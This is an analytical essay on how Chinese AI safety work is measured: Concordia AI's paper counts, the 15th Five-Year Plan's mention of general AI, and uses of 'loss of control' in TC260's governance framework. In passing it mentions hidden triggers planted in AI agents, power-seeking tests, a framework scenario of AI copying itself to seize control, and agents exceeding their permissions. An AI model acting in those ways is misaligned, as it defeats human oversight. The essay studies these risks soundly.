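Concordia AI tried to measure how much Chinese researchers are doing to make advanced AI safe. For the 2024 edition of its annual report, it collected preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review) and published papers from April 2023 to May 2024. Chinese authors had to have contributed substantially, and the research had to concern frontier models, which mainly meant large general-purpose models or AI models for scientific research. Concordia AI chose the papers itself and published the full list with a guide to its method.

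The rules for what counted as safety followed the scope of the wider report. Concordia AI excluded the security of data, computing facilities and the files that make up a trained model, as well as lethal autonomous weapons. It included the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the ability of models to withstand deliberate attacks. It then sorted the papers into these categories, which it adapted from work by the American AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues:

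| Category | What the papers are about | An example from the 2024 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Controlling what AI systems tend to do | Making models forget unwanted material |
| Robustness | Withstanding attack or disturbance | Hidden triggers planted in AI agents |
| Systemic safety | Wider dangers, such as scientific misuse and deepfakes | Watermarks for AI-written text |
| Monitoring: evaluations | Detecting dangerous abilities | Questions that test for power-seeking |
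| Monitoring: interpretability | Explaining how a model works inside | Reading a model's beliefs from its internal activity |
| Monitoring: other | Remaining work on monitoring | Checking whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy |

Concordia AI's total counts a paper on power-seeking, which is about AI that might escape human control, the same as a paper on watermarks, which could help a platform label synthetic text. One of the evaluations in the report tests whether models respect Chinese values such as harmony, which has little to do with catastrophe. To find out how many researchers study loss of control, someone would have to reclassify the papers on the public list.

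The reported rise from 6 papers a month to nearly 15 implies about 42 papers in the first seven months and 90 in the next six. If each paper were an independent event, the 95% interval for the ratio of the monthly rates would run from 1.7 to 3.6, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for the increase. One laboratory may release several papers at once, which widens the true interval, but the rise is probably still real.

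The database only covers frontier models, so it is less certain that safety research as a whole rose. If a laboratory spent 2022 defending small image classifiers against attack and then moved to large language models in late 2023, its papers would begin to enter the database even if its interest in safety had not changed. Concordia AI acknowledged that the rule excluded many safety papers about smaller models, and accepted this in exchange for a clearly defined dataset. In a period when researchers everywhere were moving to large models, the rule would make safety research appear to grow faster than it did.

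The rule also affects the comparison between categories. Concordia AI found little Chinese work on interpretability, which it attributed partly to many such papers studying smaller models. Many Chinese researchers may be studying interpretability in models that the database leaves out, so the chart alone could make the subject look more neglected than it is.

A change in the counting rule can even reverse a trend. Concordia AI listed 13 important research groups in October 2023 and 11 in May 2024, while it reported that more Chinese groups were becoming interested in AI safety. The total fell because Concordia AI had made its rule stricter. For the 2024 list, a group needed a researcher who had been among the last two or three authors, usually the senior ones, on at least three frontier safety papers. Concordia AI removed five groups that had published too little, merged two at Tsinghua University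 and added four.

### The later figures and the missing denominator

Concordia AI has published a new edition every year since 2023. The July 2026 edition came with an interactive website for exploring the results. Nathan Labenz, an American podcast host who visited China that month, described the paper database in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. He reported that Chinese output had grown from "a couple" of papers a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 a month by mid-2026.

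The size of that rise depends on the starting point. The table compares three possible starting points with 55 papers a month, the middle of the range for 2026.

| Starting figure | Papers a month | Increase by mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labenz's "couple" in 2023 | About 2 | About 28 times |
| Concordia AI's average for seven months from spring 2023 | 6 | About 9 times |
| Concordia AI's average for the following six months | Nearly 15 | Almost 4 times |

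Labenz's "couple" may refer to the first months of 2023, before the original database began, or it may just be imprecise. In either case, output rose two and a half times in roughly half a year, when large language models were new to many laboratories. Growth then slowed to about 70% a year, and output took more than two years to almost quadruple. A precise trend would require recounting the papers from the public database under one rule, because each edition's headline average reflects the papers and definitions in use at the time.

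Labenz also estimated that researchers in the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred safety papers a month. That range is too wide to show whether China produces about as many or several times fewer.

An analyst can't tell from these figures whether safety takes up a growing share of Chinese AI research without also knowing the total number of AI papers in each period. Concordia AI's two averages imply a 2.5-fold increase in safety papers in about half a year, so the total would have had to grow just as fast to keep the share constant.

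Safety's share of all Chinese AI papers almost certainly rose, because it is hard to believe that Chinese AI research as a whole grew 2.5-fold in half a year, or ninefold in the three years to mid-2026. Published totals allow only a rough check. CSET quoted a Stanford University article that said joint US–China AI papers had quintupled since 2010, to 9,660 in 2021, which works out at about 16% a year. The article said this was much faster growth than for any other pair of countries. Joint papers are an imperfect guide to all Chinese papers, however, and growth may have sped up since 2021. Blockport's *US-China AI Gap Narrows; Safety Benchmarks Lag* (2026) summarised Stanford's latest AI Index as showing that China's volume of publications had increased, but gave no annual totals.

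It started from very little. Sixty papers a month is 720 a year, far fewer than Chinese and American researchers wrote together in 2021.

The more useful denominator is the number of Chinese papers on large models, because only those could enter Concordia AI's database. That number may well have grown 2.5-fold in late 2023 and early 2024. As a hypothetical example, if Chinese researchers went from publishing 200 papers a month on large models, 6 of them about safety, to publishing 500, 15 of them about safety, the number of safety papers would rise by 150% but their share would stay at 3%. The published figures cannot rule out that researchers who work on large models were no more interested in safety than before.

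Paper counts also grow because the databases add journals and preprints over time, so a search for 通用人工智能 will return more papers even if the proportion that use the term stays the same. Databases can also shrink when they lose a source. Microsoft Academic Graph, one of the sources in CSET's merged database, closed at the end of 2021, a year before CSET's period ended. This doesn't undermine CSET's findings, because CSET didn't publish a yearly trend. But anyone using the same sources to plot the term year by year would have to check whether a fall in 2022 was only due to the loss of Microsoft Academic Graph.

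An easy remedy is to run the same search in the same database for a broad term, such as 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") or "large language model", and divide each year's original count by that year's count for the broad term.

### Two organisations with a stake in the result

CSET used keywords to find candidate papers, while Concordia AI started from a definition of the subject. But in both projects, experts made the final decision on which papers to count.

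| | CSET (2023) | Concordia AI (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Research that could lead to general AI | Safety of frontier AI |
| Period | 2018 to 2022 | April 2023 to May 2024 |
| Material | Chinese and English papers, with heavy use of Chinese journal databases | Preprints and published papers |
| Size | 850 papers | About 130, calculated from the monthly averages |
| Change over time | None reported | From 6 to nearly 15 papers a month |
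| Open to outsiders | Spreadsheet and papers, on inspection | Full list and guide to the method |

Each organisation's choice of material affected what it could find. Chinese-language journals are likely to contain the Chinese terms, but they can take months to publish a paper. Preprints appear quickly but are often in English, as were all the Chinese safety papers that The Cognitive Revolution mentioned by title. Searching an English preprint for 失控 ("loss of control") would find nothing, even if the paper were about that risk. The two collections also barely overlap in time, so comparing their counts can't show whether China puts more effort into building general AI or into making it safe.

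Some researchers appear in both counts. Yang Yaodong of Peking University was one of the ten most prolific authors in CSET's collection, where his work on reinforcement learning counted as research toward general AI. Concordia AI cited him for papers on alignment, including one on how a weaker model might correct a stronger one. An American analyst worried about Chinese competition could cite his publications, and so could someone arguing that China takes safety seriously, though he may simply be interested in both general AI and safety.

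Each organisation has an interest in its subject. CSET used the study to argue that the United States needs a national programme to monitor foreign science through public sources. William Hannas, its lead author, was previously the Central Intelligence Agency's senior expert on such monitoring of China. The case for monitoring is stronger if Chinese research on general AI is serious. But in the same study CSET also recommended contact with Chinese scientists on AI safety, and warned that excessive secrecy on either side could lead to false assumptions like those behind the Cold War "missile gap".

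Concordia AI wants more safety research in China, so it has an interest in a rising count. It also works with people whose papers it counts. It wrote a framework for managing frontier AI risks with Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, according to *Chinese AI*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* reported that the lab accounted for roughly one in ten papers in Concordia AI's database. These are good reasons to test the borderline cases, though they don't show that anyone miscounted.

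Concordia AI's count is easier to adjust because a sceptic can remove every paper on watermarks or deepfakes from its list and count again. Outsiders can inspect CSET's spreadsheet and the 850 papers to check what it included, but they cannot easily judge what it left out. Two readers could still apply the stated rules to a sample of candidate papers from either project and measure how often they agreed.

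### What papers reveal about researchers and officials

A paper shows that at least one researcher had the skill, time and money to study a subject, but it is a less reliable guide to what that researcher believes. Labenz asked a Chinese professor who had published extensively on AI safety whether colleagues compared estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe over lunch, as some Americans do. The professor said they did not and seemed surprised by the question. Labenz also saw presenters credit American and British safety organisations as inspiration at the launch of a safety centre at Tsinghua University. The number of Chinese papers on AI safety may therefore grow partly because the topic has become established abroad and offers good problems to solve.

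Paper counts can also understate concern. ChinaTalk described talented people in Beijing who wanted to work on AI safety full-time but found few jobs outside poorly funded doctoral programmes. Chinese law makes it hard for independent organisations to raise money, especially from abroad, which leaves the state to pay for much of the work. A large government grant to universities for research on robustness would raise the number of papers, and a cut would lower it, even if concern stayed the same.

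SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reported that only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and nine had one by launch. The companies may have run private tests, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers. But the review gives a share of a known total, and it shows that a country can produce dozens of safety papers a month while its companies publish test results for very few of their products.

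The result here also depends on whether one counts companies or models. Labenz reported that five of ten Chinese companies publish safety evaluations, a much higher share than 3.6%. The two figures are compatible, since a company that published a safety evaluation for one model and released 80 others without one would count toward the first figure, but only one of its 81 models would count toward the second.

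Research output can grow quickly while official priorities stay the same, because officials work under different pressures than either group does. A professor gains from a publishable result about a distant danger, whereas a ministry has to set priorities among industrial growth, employment, censorship and national security. In the same 2024 report that recorded the surge in papers, Concordia AI found that influential industry associations were concentrating on content and data security instead of frontier risks. The think tank in Concordia AI's newsletter similarly gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority.

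Analysts need separate evidence about officials' views, even when they suspect those views are changing in the same direction as scientists'. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued that both scientists and public officials in China were changing their views of AI safety, and dated the first signs among leading scientists to around 2020. It gave the early example of Gao Wen, who co-wrote a paper on the subject in 2021. Gao directs a major state laboratory, but a rise in papers by people like him would not show whether ministers had read them.

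A few people work on both AI research and official standards. Zhou Bowen runs Shanghai AI Lab and also chairs the AI safety standards group at TC260, the official standards committee. ChinaTalk called that group arguably the most consequential AI safety body in China. People like Zhou can quickly bring ideas from research papers into official documents. If the same warning appears in the lab's papers and in a TC260 text, the two may not be independent signs of concern, because the same few people may have written both.

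## The 15th Five-Year Plan and the dispute over when general AI first appeared

In March 2026, the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030 and briefly mentions general AI. Ministries have to help carry out the plan, whereas they can ignore a research paper. English-language analysts soon described the mention as a first, but they disagreed about what it was the first of and whether the Chinese term meant what Americans mean by AGI.

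Most of their evidence comes from close reading. The few counts involved are small enough to check by hand.

### The sentence in chapter 12

The official text, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026), has 62 chapters. The reference to general AI is in chapter 12, on the supply of computing power, algorithms and data. In one sentence, the planners encourage innovation in multimodal AI (which combines text, images and sound), AI agents, embodied intelligence (AI in robots and other machines) and swarm intelligence. That sentence ends with 探索通用人工智能发展路径 (tansuo tongyong rengong zhineng fazhan lujing), "explore development paths for general AI".

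In the NPC's gazette, a line break splits the term after 通用, so a search of the unprepared PDF text would miss it.

A search for 通用人工智能 would miss a related phrase in the plan. The list of frontier research projects includes, under brain science, 构建类脑通用智能系统 (goujian leinao tongyong zhineng xitong), "build brain-inspired general intelligence systems". Here 通用 ("general") comes directly before 智能 ("intelligence"), as in the English "general intelligence". The verb is also stronger, since the planners want to "build" these systems but only to "explore" paths for general AI. Neither Concordia AI's commentary on the plan nor DigiChina's forum discusses this phrase.

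### Thirty mentions of AI, or more than fifty

*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, is subtitled "A close look at all 30 mentions of AI". In the DigiChina forum, Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions in the plan.

By a hand count, the first 32 chapters use 人工智能 50 times, with 42 uses in 30 sentences and eight in headings. The later chapters must add at least one more, because Concordia AI reports a passage on monitoring AI's effect on the labour market that is not in the first 32. Its figure of 30 therefore cannot be a raw count of the word. Concordia AI may have grouped nearby uses into passages. Chorzempa's figure of 52 is correct for the final text only if the last 30 chapters use the word exactly twice. He may have left out some headings, or counted a draft or an English translation.

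These differences affect comparisons between the two plans. Chorzempa's count rises from six in the 14th plan to 52 in the 15th, a nearly ninefold increase. Replacing his 52 with Concordia AI's 30 gives a fivefold increase. The new plan is nowhere near five times as long as the old one, so length can't explain either increase.

Comparing only the chapter titles would miss the change. All four chapters on digital development in the 14th plan (*中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十四个五年规划和 2035 年远景目标纲要*) have 数字 (shuzi, "digital") in their titles. The equivalent chapters of the new plan have titles about computing power, algorithms, data and 数智 (shuzhi), a blend of "digital" and "intelligent". Neither set of titles contains 人工智能.

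Concordia AI's staff also compared the two plans' goals for AI and concluded that the 14th plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research, whereas the 15th is mostly about putting it to productive use. Paul Triolo told DigiChina that this is partly because officials drafted the 14th plan before generative AI became the main field of technological competition and before the United States imposed sweeping controls on chip exports. Many mentions of AI in the new plan concern familiar goals such as chips, data, factories and public services. Only one of the 50 mentions in the first 32 chapters is part of the term 通用人工智能 (general AI).

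### What each analyst called a first

Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) called the plan the "first consequential national policy document" to mention AGI. Concordia AI claimed more narrowly that the plan was the term's first appearance in a major national policy document since a brief mention at a Politburo study session in 2023.

The mention came in the official summary, or readout, of a late April 2023 meeting of the Politburo, a group of 24 senior Party leaders. In the readout, the Politburo urges officials to 重视通用人工智能发展 (zhongshi tongyong rengong zhineng fazhan), "attach importance to the development of general AI", create an environment for innovation and guard against risks. Fynn Heide of GovAI, a research organisation, writes in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that this was the first Politburo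 readout to promote general AI.

All these claims have to account for the *新一代人工智能发展规划* (New Generation AI Development Plan), which the State Council, China's cabinet, dated 8 July 2017. Its research topics include 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, "data-driven mathematical models and theories of general AI". The China analyst Kyle Chan checked official texts for the term and reported in *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) that the 2017 plan mentions it once in passing.

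If Trivium's claim is about words, one mention is enough to refute it. The 2017 plan was national and has guided Chinese AI policy ever since, so Trivium could hardly call it inconsequential. Trivium could reply that a line in a list of research topics isn't a policy on AGI, but the same objection might apply to the new plan's half-sentence. It could also reply that 通用人工智能 meant something else in 2017, but it would need evidence that the meaning had changed by 2026.

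A text search can also miss the term in the 2017 plan by accident. Searching one PDF copy of the State Council document for 人工智能 finds nothing, even though the term is in the title, because the extracted text has look-alike characters in place of 人 and 工.

The Jamestown Foundation argues that AGI has been an aim of Chinese policy since 2017, and CSET has also linked Chinese research on general AI to the 2017 plan. Jamestown bases its argument partly on the phrase about mathematical models and partly on another about AI with strong powers of generalisation. But later in the same article, it claims that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" 通用人工智能 by name, although a phrase it has already quoted contains the term.

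The Jamestown article relies more on interpretation for later years. In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI+" opinions, a policy for spreading AI through the economy. The Jamestown Foundation describes them as making "applied AGI" a benchmark for national modernisation, but Chan found no direct reference to AGI in them. The closest passage in CSET's translation, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), supports exploring several technical paths and new designs for AI models.

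The "AI+" opinions set ambitious targets for the latest smart devices and AI agents, with a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. But these targets measure how widely people use AI, and officials could meet them without any system approaching human ability across all kinds of tasks.

Chan and the Jamestown Foundation also disagree about Xi Jinping's remarks to the Politburo in April 2025. Jamestown inferred tacit support for AGI from Xi's call to seize the advantage in AI, while Chan stressed that Xi did not mention AGI. Counting the term cannot settle this disagreement, because Jamestown's claim is about the leadership's intentions.

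The results for the exact term are as follows:

| Document | Date | Issuer | Raw count of 通用人工智能 | Exact phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Generation AI Development Plan | July 2017 | State Council | 1 | 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论 |
| 14th Five-Year Plan | March 2021 | National People's Congress | None reported | None |
| Politburo readout | April 2023 | Politburo | 1 | 重视通用人工智能发展 |
| Measures to promote general AI | May 2023 | Beijing municipal government | At least 2, including the title | 探索通用人工智能新路径 |
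| "AI+" opinions | August 2025 | State Council | 0 | None |
| 15th Five-Year Plan | March 2026 | National People's Congress | 1 | 探索通用人工智能发展路径 |

The Beijing measures are municipal, but their wording is very close to the 2026 plan's. In 2023 the city government wrote of exploring "new paths" for general AI, and three years later the national planners wrote of exploring "development paths". The planners may have borrowed the phrase, or both may have used a stock official expression. Either way, the wording was less new in 2026 than its use in a five-year plan.

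### Choosing a first by choosing the rules

Most of the disagreement disappears once each claim comes with its rules. Among the documents above, the earliest example depends on what the analyst admits:

| What the analyst admits | Earliest example |
|---|---|
| Any national policy document that contains the exact term | The 2017 plan |
| Politburo readouts that promote general AI | The April 2023 readout |
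| Local policies that make general AI a goal | Beijing's measures of May 2023 |
| Five-year plans only | The 15th plan |
| Passages about broadly capable AI, with or without the term | No clear start; Jamestown begins with the 2017 plan |

Concordia AI's "first since 2023" is the most defensible of the broad claims, because the "AI+" opinions, the obvious place to look for an earlier use, do not contain the term. But the claim still depends on the word "major", because the gap closes if local policies are counted. The term remained in use during those three years, mostly at lower levels of the hierarchy. Jamestown Foundation lists a three-year action plan in Anhui province, a new centre at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2024 and a Shanghai notice in April 2025.

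A claim about a term's first appearance is also easier to disprove than a claim about a trend. One overlooked document can disprove it, while missing one document out of hundreds would hardly change an estimate of how fast a term is spreading. Neither Trivium's claim nor Concordia AI's came with a list of the documents searched.

A second example is a heading in Concordia AI's commentary, which says that AI safety has entered a five-year plan for the first time. The text below it acknowledges that the 14th plan briefly mentioned speeding up innovation in AI safety technology. The 2026 plan added more detail, spread over several sections, but the heading suggests that officials had only just taken up the subject.

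### Testing the translations on the sentences

The date of the first mention matters only if 通用人工智能 means what readers think it means. Concordia AI cautioned that the term can be translated as "artificial general intelligence" or "general artificial intelligence", and does not necessarily have the same connotations as the English "AGI". Johanna Costigan went further in the DigiChina forum, reading it as "general-purpose", so that "general" describes what people can use the tool for. Chan made a similar argument about most official texts.

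In their interview with Kuo, Hannas and Chang of CSET treated the Chinese and English terms as interchangeable and loosely defined AGI as the ability to learn any intellectual task that a human can. They argued that China and the West have the same "endgame" in mind.

CSET's thousands of documents are good evidence of how Chinese writers on AI generally use the term. They are weaker evidence of how officials use it, since officials may pick up a scientific term and use it more loosely. Heide allowed for this in a footnote that translated the term as AGI, general AI or general-purpose AI, depending on context.

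One way to test the translations is to replace 通用人工智能 in each sentence with "general-purpose AI models like those already on the market". If the sentence still makes sense, the term doesn't have to refer to anything more advanced.

The test is inconclusive for the 2017 plan. The large language models that people now call general-purpose did not yet exist, so "general AI" had to refer to future technology. But a mathematical theory of general AI could be a theory of human-level AI or just of programs that handle more than one kind of task.

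The April 2023 readout passes easily. The Politburo met about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a call to develop general AI and create an environment for innovation would be a natural response to chatbots. Local officials seem to have understood it that way. Within weeks, Beijing's city government issued its measures and an industry partnership plan with "general AI" in its title, both of which concentrated on large models.

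The Beijing documents, as Heide summarises them, set out practical measures. The city planned a "compute partnership" between Alibaba's cloud business and a supercomputing centre, which would pool computing power and subsidise it for teams building large models. It also set up a "data partnership" with nine initial members. Chan observed that "AI" and "general AI" are almost interchangeable in such passages.

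The substitution fails in some passages of the same documents. The city wanted its researchers to look for alternative ways of building general AI systems, and the measures mention embodied and brain-inspired systems as new paths. New paths would be unnecessary if the term referred only to products already on the market. The city's officials evidently used 通用人工智能 both for the large models of 2023 and for something more capable that those models might not lead to.

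They also took an interest in making models follow human intentions, a central concern of AI safety research. This interest could be a sign of worry about advanced AI, but developers of ordinary chatbots also need models that follow intentions, since a model that misunderstands instructions is a poor product.

Other local uses also fit the looser meaning. In December 2023, Inner Mongolia held a competition for applications of general AI, and the Jamestown Foundation reports that more than 120 companies took part. These companies must have been applying existing technology. The Jamestown article presents the competition as part of China's pursuit of AGI, but the competition is better evidence that large models, and the new term along with them, had become popular.

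A *People's Daily* article from 2023 is harder to classify. Chan cites ChinaTalk's argument that this article clarified the Politburo's meaning by contrasting general AI with specialised AI, which can do only specific tasks. The article does draw this contrast, which supports the "general-purpose" translation. But in the passage that Chan quotes, it also calls general AI 强人工智能, "strong AI", and compares its ability to draw inferences with a person's. The *Economic Daily*, another state newspaper, defined general AI as AI with universality, autonomy, creativity and the ability to learn, according to Heide. Both definitions describe more than a tool with many uses, though neither requires AI to match people at every intellectual task.

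The 2026 plan is the best evidence for a more ambitious reading of 通用人工智能 ("general AI"). Immediately after the call to explore paths for general AI, the National People's Congress text uses a separate phrase for existing technology, 通用大模型 (tongyong da moxing, "general-purpose large models"), which officials wanted to develop alongside specialised models for particular industries. If the two terms meant the same thing, the planners would be asking for exploration of a route to a technology and, in the next sentence, for continued development of that same technology.

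The plan uses 通用 to mean "general-purpose" elsewhere, so Costigan's translation is a natural one. It contrasts 通用 quantum computers with 专用 (zhuanyong, "special-purpose") ones, and lists "general-purpose" computers for satellites. But Costigan also took the word "pathways" to indicate a longer-term goal, which suggests a system considerably more general than those of early 2026.

The evidence doesn't support a single translation for every document. Hannas and Chang are right that the Chinese term can refer to AGI, but translating it as "AGI" everywhere would make a regional competition for chatbot applications look like part of a race to match human intelligence. Chan and Costigan are right to be wary of that, although "general-purpose AI" seems too weak for the 2026 sentence. "General AI" keeps the ambiguity, so it is the safer translation when the context doesn't settle the meaning.

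The practical solution for a term count is to code each hit as referring to existing large models, to more capable future AI, or to neither clearly. On the evidence here, the 2026 plan refers to more capable future AI, the 2023 readout most plausibly refers to existing models, and the 2017 plan does not clearly refer to either. Each document contains one hit, so a raw count would treat these different uses as the same.

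Chinese executives are often clearer than officials. Chan quotes Alibaba's Wu Yongming, who used the English abbreviation AGI and defined it as a system with humans' general cognitive abilities. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also used the English abbreviation when he described AGI as his company's goal. Government drafters neither wrote "AGI" nor added such a definition.

### What one mention shows about ambition and fear

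Five-year plans shape budgets and officials' incentives for years, according to Concordia AI, so even a short phrase can have consequences. A university seeking money for general AI research can now cite the plan, as can a ministry that wants to set up a programme. The phrase also makes it hard to argue that China's leaders reject general AI as a goal or have never considered it.

However, the planners committed to very little. They use the same verb, 探索 ("explore"), when they propose spring and autumn holidays for schoolchildren, but they call for full implementation of the "AI+" programme. The National People's Congress text has 20 headline indicators, on matters such as economic growth, life expectancy and forest cover, and none of them measures AI directly. The AI entry in the list of frontier research projects covers chips, software, model design and safety technology, but does not mention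 general AI.

The specialists in the DigiChina forum also gave the phrase little attention. Only two of the nine, Triolo and Costigan, discussed it. Chorzempa mentioned AGI only to describe the American laboratories, and the others wrote about subjects such as coal, cybersecurity and using computing power more efficiently. Costigan noted that the government's annual work report, published at the same time, does not mention AGI, and concluded that Beijing considers it worth pursuing but not urgent enough for a one-year agenda.

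Chan looked for signs of urgency in the government's actions. He argued that a country racing toward AGI would import as many advanced Nvidia chips as it could, take control of the large technology companies' data centres and keep its best models secret. In February 2026, he found that Beijing was limiting chip imports to protect its own industry, leaving the data centres with the companies and promoting open-source models. These tests are useful, but they would not detect a government that wanted general AI eventually and thought it had time. The Jamestown Foundation argues that Beijing sees wide use of AI and frontier research as supporting each other. If so, spending on ordinary applications would not be evidence against a longer-term ambition to build general AI.

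All of this evidence is consistent with a modest but real ambition. The plan's openness to several technical routes, including robotics and brain-inspired systems, also fits. Concordia AI took this openness as a sign that Beijing was not relying solely on larger language models.

The plan mentions general AI in chapter 12, in a sentence about encouraging innovation. We can't infer from this whether the planners fear general AI, because someone can want it whether or not they think it is dangerous. The main passage on AI risk comes two chapters later, where the planners call for managing risks throughout an AI system's life, with monitoring, early warnings and emergency response. Concordia AI traced this language to Xi's remarks of April 2025. The only specific harms it found in the plan were data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches.

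This doesn't prove that officials were unconcerned about losing control of AI. Concordia AI thought it made sense to describe safeguards in general terms in a document that has to last five years, and these could cover dangers the planners did not name. Some people at the same political meetings were more explicit. Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin and a delegate to the advisory body that meets alongside the NPC, warned that AI with "superhuman" capabilities could escape human control. His remark is better evidence of fear than the plan's reference to general AI, although he also called for more use of AI in cyber defence, which is his company's business.

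If anything, the passage on general AI in the 2023 readout had more to do with danger than the one in the 2026 plan. The Politburo followed its call to develop general AI with a call to guard against unspecified risks, while the 2026 plan went on to give instructions for developing large models. A table of term counts doesn't show this difference, because each passage counts as one mention.

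## Loss of control in three editions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

Much of the disagreement over the 15th Five-Year Plan arose because analysts compared it with other kinds of documents, such as Politburo readouts and city policies. The AI Safety Governance Framework allows a fairer comparison. TC260, the official standards committee, published the first edition in September 2024 and has revised it every September since. The three editions have the same publisher and purpose and a similar outline, so a change in their use of 失控 ("loss of control") is less likely to result from a difference in document type.

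Even for these three editions, most of the useful evidence comes from close reading. A hand count of the opening pages of the 2026 edition mainly shows what a search for 失控 finds and misses.

### Who writes it and who has to follow it

TC260 works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. It released edition 1.0 on 9 September 2024 at the main forum of China Cybersecurity Week in Guangzhou, according to Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). It released edition 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and edition 3.0 on 14 September 2026, also during Cybersecurity Week.

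Many organisations contribute to the framework. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that the acknowledgements of edition 2.0 list research laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. The South Korean OhmyNews article *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* reported that 26 bodies participated in edition 3.0.

However, the organisation leading the work has changed. According to the regulator's notice for edition 2.0, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, organised the drafting. The notice for edition 3.0, republished as Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), credits TC260, names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre under the CAC, and does not mention CNCERT. Some of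 the changes in wording between 2025 and 2026 could simply reflect the new drafters' preferences.

Companies do not have to comply with the framework. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), said that edition 3.0 is guidance, not compulsory law, but that regulators can measure companies against it. Sheehan and Singer likened edition 2.0 to the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but expected China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. Within four months of releasing edition 1.0, TC260 drafted a plan for the standards needed to implement it. Ten days after edition 2.0 came out, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks.

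A risk in the framework may therefore later become the subject of a standard. TC260 may also leave it out, as it did with the long-term risks in its February 2024 document when it first drafted a national standard from that document.

### What a search finds in each edition

This comparison uses the official English translation of edition 1.0, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024). It takes the Chinese text of edition 2.0 from passages in *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). It uses only the first eight pages, about a sixth, of the Chinese text of edition 3.0, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026).

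| Edition | Text examined | Hits for the search term | Other wording for AI escaping human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | English translation, between 4,000 and 5,000 words, without the closing table | "Loss of control": 1 | "Uncontrollable": 1 |
| 2.0 (2025) | Chinese passages in the Tsinghua glossary | 失控: at least 6 | 脱离人类控制: at least 1 |
| 3.0 (2026) | Chinese pages 1 to 8, from the preface into the second box in section 2.2.3, about 4,900 characters | 失控: 3, plus 1 in the contents list | 脱离人类控制: 1; 超出人类的预判和掌控: 1 |

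The counts of one, six and three hits do not show a trend because the three texts are too different. The first is a translation. The second consists of passages that Li Qiang, who wrote the glossary, chose for their relevance to loss of control, so a rate calculated from them would be meaningless. Only the third is a continuous stretch of Chinese, and it has about 6.1 hits per 10,000 characters.

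That rate also depends heavily on one principle of 97 characters, not counting punctuation, which contains two of the three hits. Without that principle, the rate would be about 2 per 10,000. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for the rest of the document, because drafters use a word like 失控 where the subject calls for it.

In edition 1.0, the search for "loss of control" has zero precision and zero recall. The only hit is in a passage about AI in finance, energy, transport and similar fields, and it refers to ordinary system failure, where misuse or outside attacks could make systems slow down, stop or go out of control. In the edition's only takeover scenario, AI copies itself and tries to seize control from humans. The search misses this scenario because its heading calls the risk AI "becoming uncontrollable".

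### Four uses of 失控 in edition 3.0

The four hits in the 2026 text are few enough to examine individually.

| Place | Wording | What is out of control | Is AI escaping human control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents list | 防范失控, "prevent loss of control" | AI in general | Duplicate of the heading |
| Heading of principle 1.5 | 防范失控 | AI in general | Yes |
| Text of principle 1.5 | 智能体行为失控, "AI agents' behaviour going out of control" | The behaviour of AI agents | Possibly |
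| Section 2.2.2(d) | 单体失控, "a single unit going out of control" | One robot or vehicle in a group | No |

The last hit is in a passage on robots and other machines that work in groups, for example in warehouses or on production lines. The framework lists flawed communication protocols, cascading faults and a single unit going out of control as possible causes of a chain of accidents. Loss of control in this sense would include a warehouse robot veering into a shelf.

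The phrase 行为失控 ("behaviour going out of control") is harder to classify. Li quotes a white paper on agent safety that defines it as an agent leaving its preset course because of a mismatched goal, poor resource management or "evolutionary drift", with unpredictable physical consequences. That definition could describe an AI system that resists its operators or one that is badly configured. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）*, a legal guide for companies, treats it as a compliance problem, alongside agents exceeding their permissions. Chinese regulators listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk in their May 2026 policy on agents, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

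The context of principle 1.5 favours the more serious meaning, because the passage ends with a call to keep AI under human control at all times. But a careful coder could still mark this hit as unclear. If we exclude the contents list, precision is one in three when the coder rejects unclear cases and two in three when the coder accepts them.

A different definition would make all three hits relevant. Li found no established definition of 失控 for AI in Chinese writing and proposed that an AI system is out of control if it does not operate according to the goals people intended, or if people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. The stray warehouse robot meets the first condition. Precision could therefore range from 0.33 to 1, depending on the codebook.

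### Graver passages without the word

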